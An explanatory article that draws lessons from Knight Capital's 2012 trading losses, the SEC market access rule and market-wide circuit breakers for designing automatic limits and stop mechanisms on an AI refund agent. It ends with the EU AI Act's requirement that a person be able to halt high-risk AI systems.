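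The SEC identified several missing controls. Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it, a check like the rule that refunds on an order can't exceed the payment. Many of the unwanted trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but no software stopped trading when the account exceeded it. If the $6.65 billion in positions had built up evenly and all gone through that account, an automatic limit would have stopped trading in about a second.

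Instead, Knight relied on people watching a screen that did not display the limits, raised no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior employees saw the positions growing soon after the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. They also had no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. A written rule to disconnect first and diagnose later would have spared them that decision.

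Knight had an earlier failure in October 2011, when it mistakenly used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but did not check whether its other systems could also send bad orders. A team investigating the cause of a halt should also check its other agents for the same weakness.

### The market access rule

Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers connected to an exchange to have controls that block orders above preset credit or capital limits, orders with an erroneous price or size, and apparent duplicates. Brokers must review the controls regularly, and the chief executive must certify them every year. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

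These controls also have to be in the right place to work. Knight had checks in the systems that passed orders to the router, but the router multiplied the orders after those checks. The SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls immediately before orders reached the market. For the same reason, the refund agent's limit belongs at the sender.

### Market-wide halts

The exchanges' own circuit breakers respond to falling prices, whatever the cause. They measure the fall in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, from the previous day's close:

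| Fall in the index | Effect on trading |
|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 13% | 15-minute halt, if before 3:25 p.m. |
| 20% | Halt for the rest of the day |

The exchanges took decades to arrive at these thresholds. They set the first ones in points of the Dow Jones index, and in 1988 the lower threshold of 250 points equalled a 12% fall. By October 1997 share prices had risen so much that a fall of only 4.54% was enough to reach a newer threshold of 350 points and halt trading. The SEC's staff concluded that the threshold was far too sensitive. The exchanges then moved to thresholds of 10%, 20% and 30%. After a sudden fall of about 9% in May 2010 failed to trigger a halt, they lowered the thresholds to the current levels.

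As its sales grow, a shop that sets its breaker in dollars will have the same trouble. A threshold set as a multiple of recent refunds would adjust automatically, but a gradual rise in improper refunds would raise it too, so a person should review any change.

Under the current thresholds, trading stopped for 15 minutes on four days in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. Each time, the index had fallen 7%, and it later fell further but did not reach 13%.

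| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% |

The MWCB Working Group found that the exchanges halted all 9,000-plus stocks and funds in time, but some trading in related markets continued. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades that reached the reporting system after the halts began. CME, the main futures exchange, learned of each halt on a conference call and had to stop trading by hand, which took about a minute each time. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts during those delays, and CME cancelled none of them.

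### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

Traders who expect a halt might rush to sell before it begins and so trigger it, a possibility known as the magnet effect. An advisory group to the SEC raised this concern in 2016, citing some evidence from China that selling intensified as prices approached a threshold.

The MWCB Working Group found no evidence of the effect at 7% or 13%, and drew no conclusion about 20%, which the market has not reached under the current rules. Its evidence is indirect, since it relies on the index having settled at levels unrelated to either threshold. WFE, the exchanges' trade body, tested the effect more directly using detailed records of trades and quotes. It found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts rather than rush to trade. Exchanges have an interest in showing that their halts work, but the data come from actual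 trading.

Evidence on what happened after the halts is more mixed. WFE found that returns stabilised and selling pressure eased. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that prices became more volatile and trading more costly immediately after reopening, although trading volume rose and investors bought more of the hardest-hit stocks. The MWCB Working Group reports that volatility soon subsided, but one part of its report says volatility returned to January's low levels, while another says it generally matched the rest of that turbulent spring.

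MIT Sloan describes a more critical paper, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, by Chen and co-authors. In their mathematical model, the mere presence of a circuit breaker generally lowers share prices. This result is theoretical and does not measure what happened in March 2020. All four halts that month occurred within ten days, during the same crisis, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without them.

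### Where the comparison with agents holds and fails

Knight was in much the same position as the operator of an AI agent. It ran fast software that acted in other organisations' systems, and its losses grew faster than its employees could diagnose the fault.

An exchange can stop everyone who trades on it and can sometimes cancel trades, as the options exchanges did. The shop can stop its own agent, but not the customers, suppliers and other companies' agents that have already responded to it. The shop also can't cancel a completed refund by itself. The payment provider is more like an exchange, so a limit or emergency block that the provider enforces would be valuable, if it offers one.

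The halts also differ in purpose. A market-wide halt gives people time to reconsider prices, and trading then resumes automatically, whereas an agent's breaker should stay open. The refund agent also need not be given its breaker's threshold, so the studies of the magnet effect offer little guidance on how it would behave near that threshold.

### The stop requirement in the EU's AI Act

Trading law requires automatic controls, whereas the EU's AI Act requires that a person be able to intervene. Under the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, those who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state".

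The article does not define a safe state or set a deadline for reaching it. A button that only ends an agent's model loop might not comply, since queued payments could still go out. Knight's experience also suggests that operators need instructions on when to press the button.

The requirement does not apply yet. Under a July 2026 amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, it will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those listed in the Act's Annex III. It will apply from August 2, 2028 to systems that are high-risk because they are part of certain regulated products. A system already in service by the relevant date is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and operators of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even without such a change.
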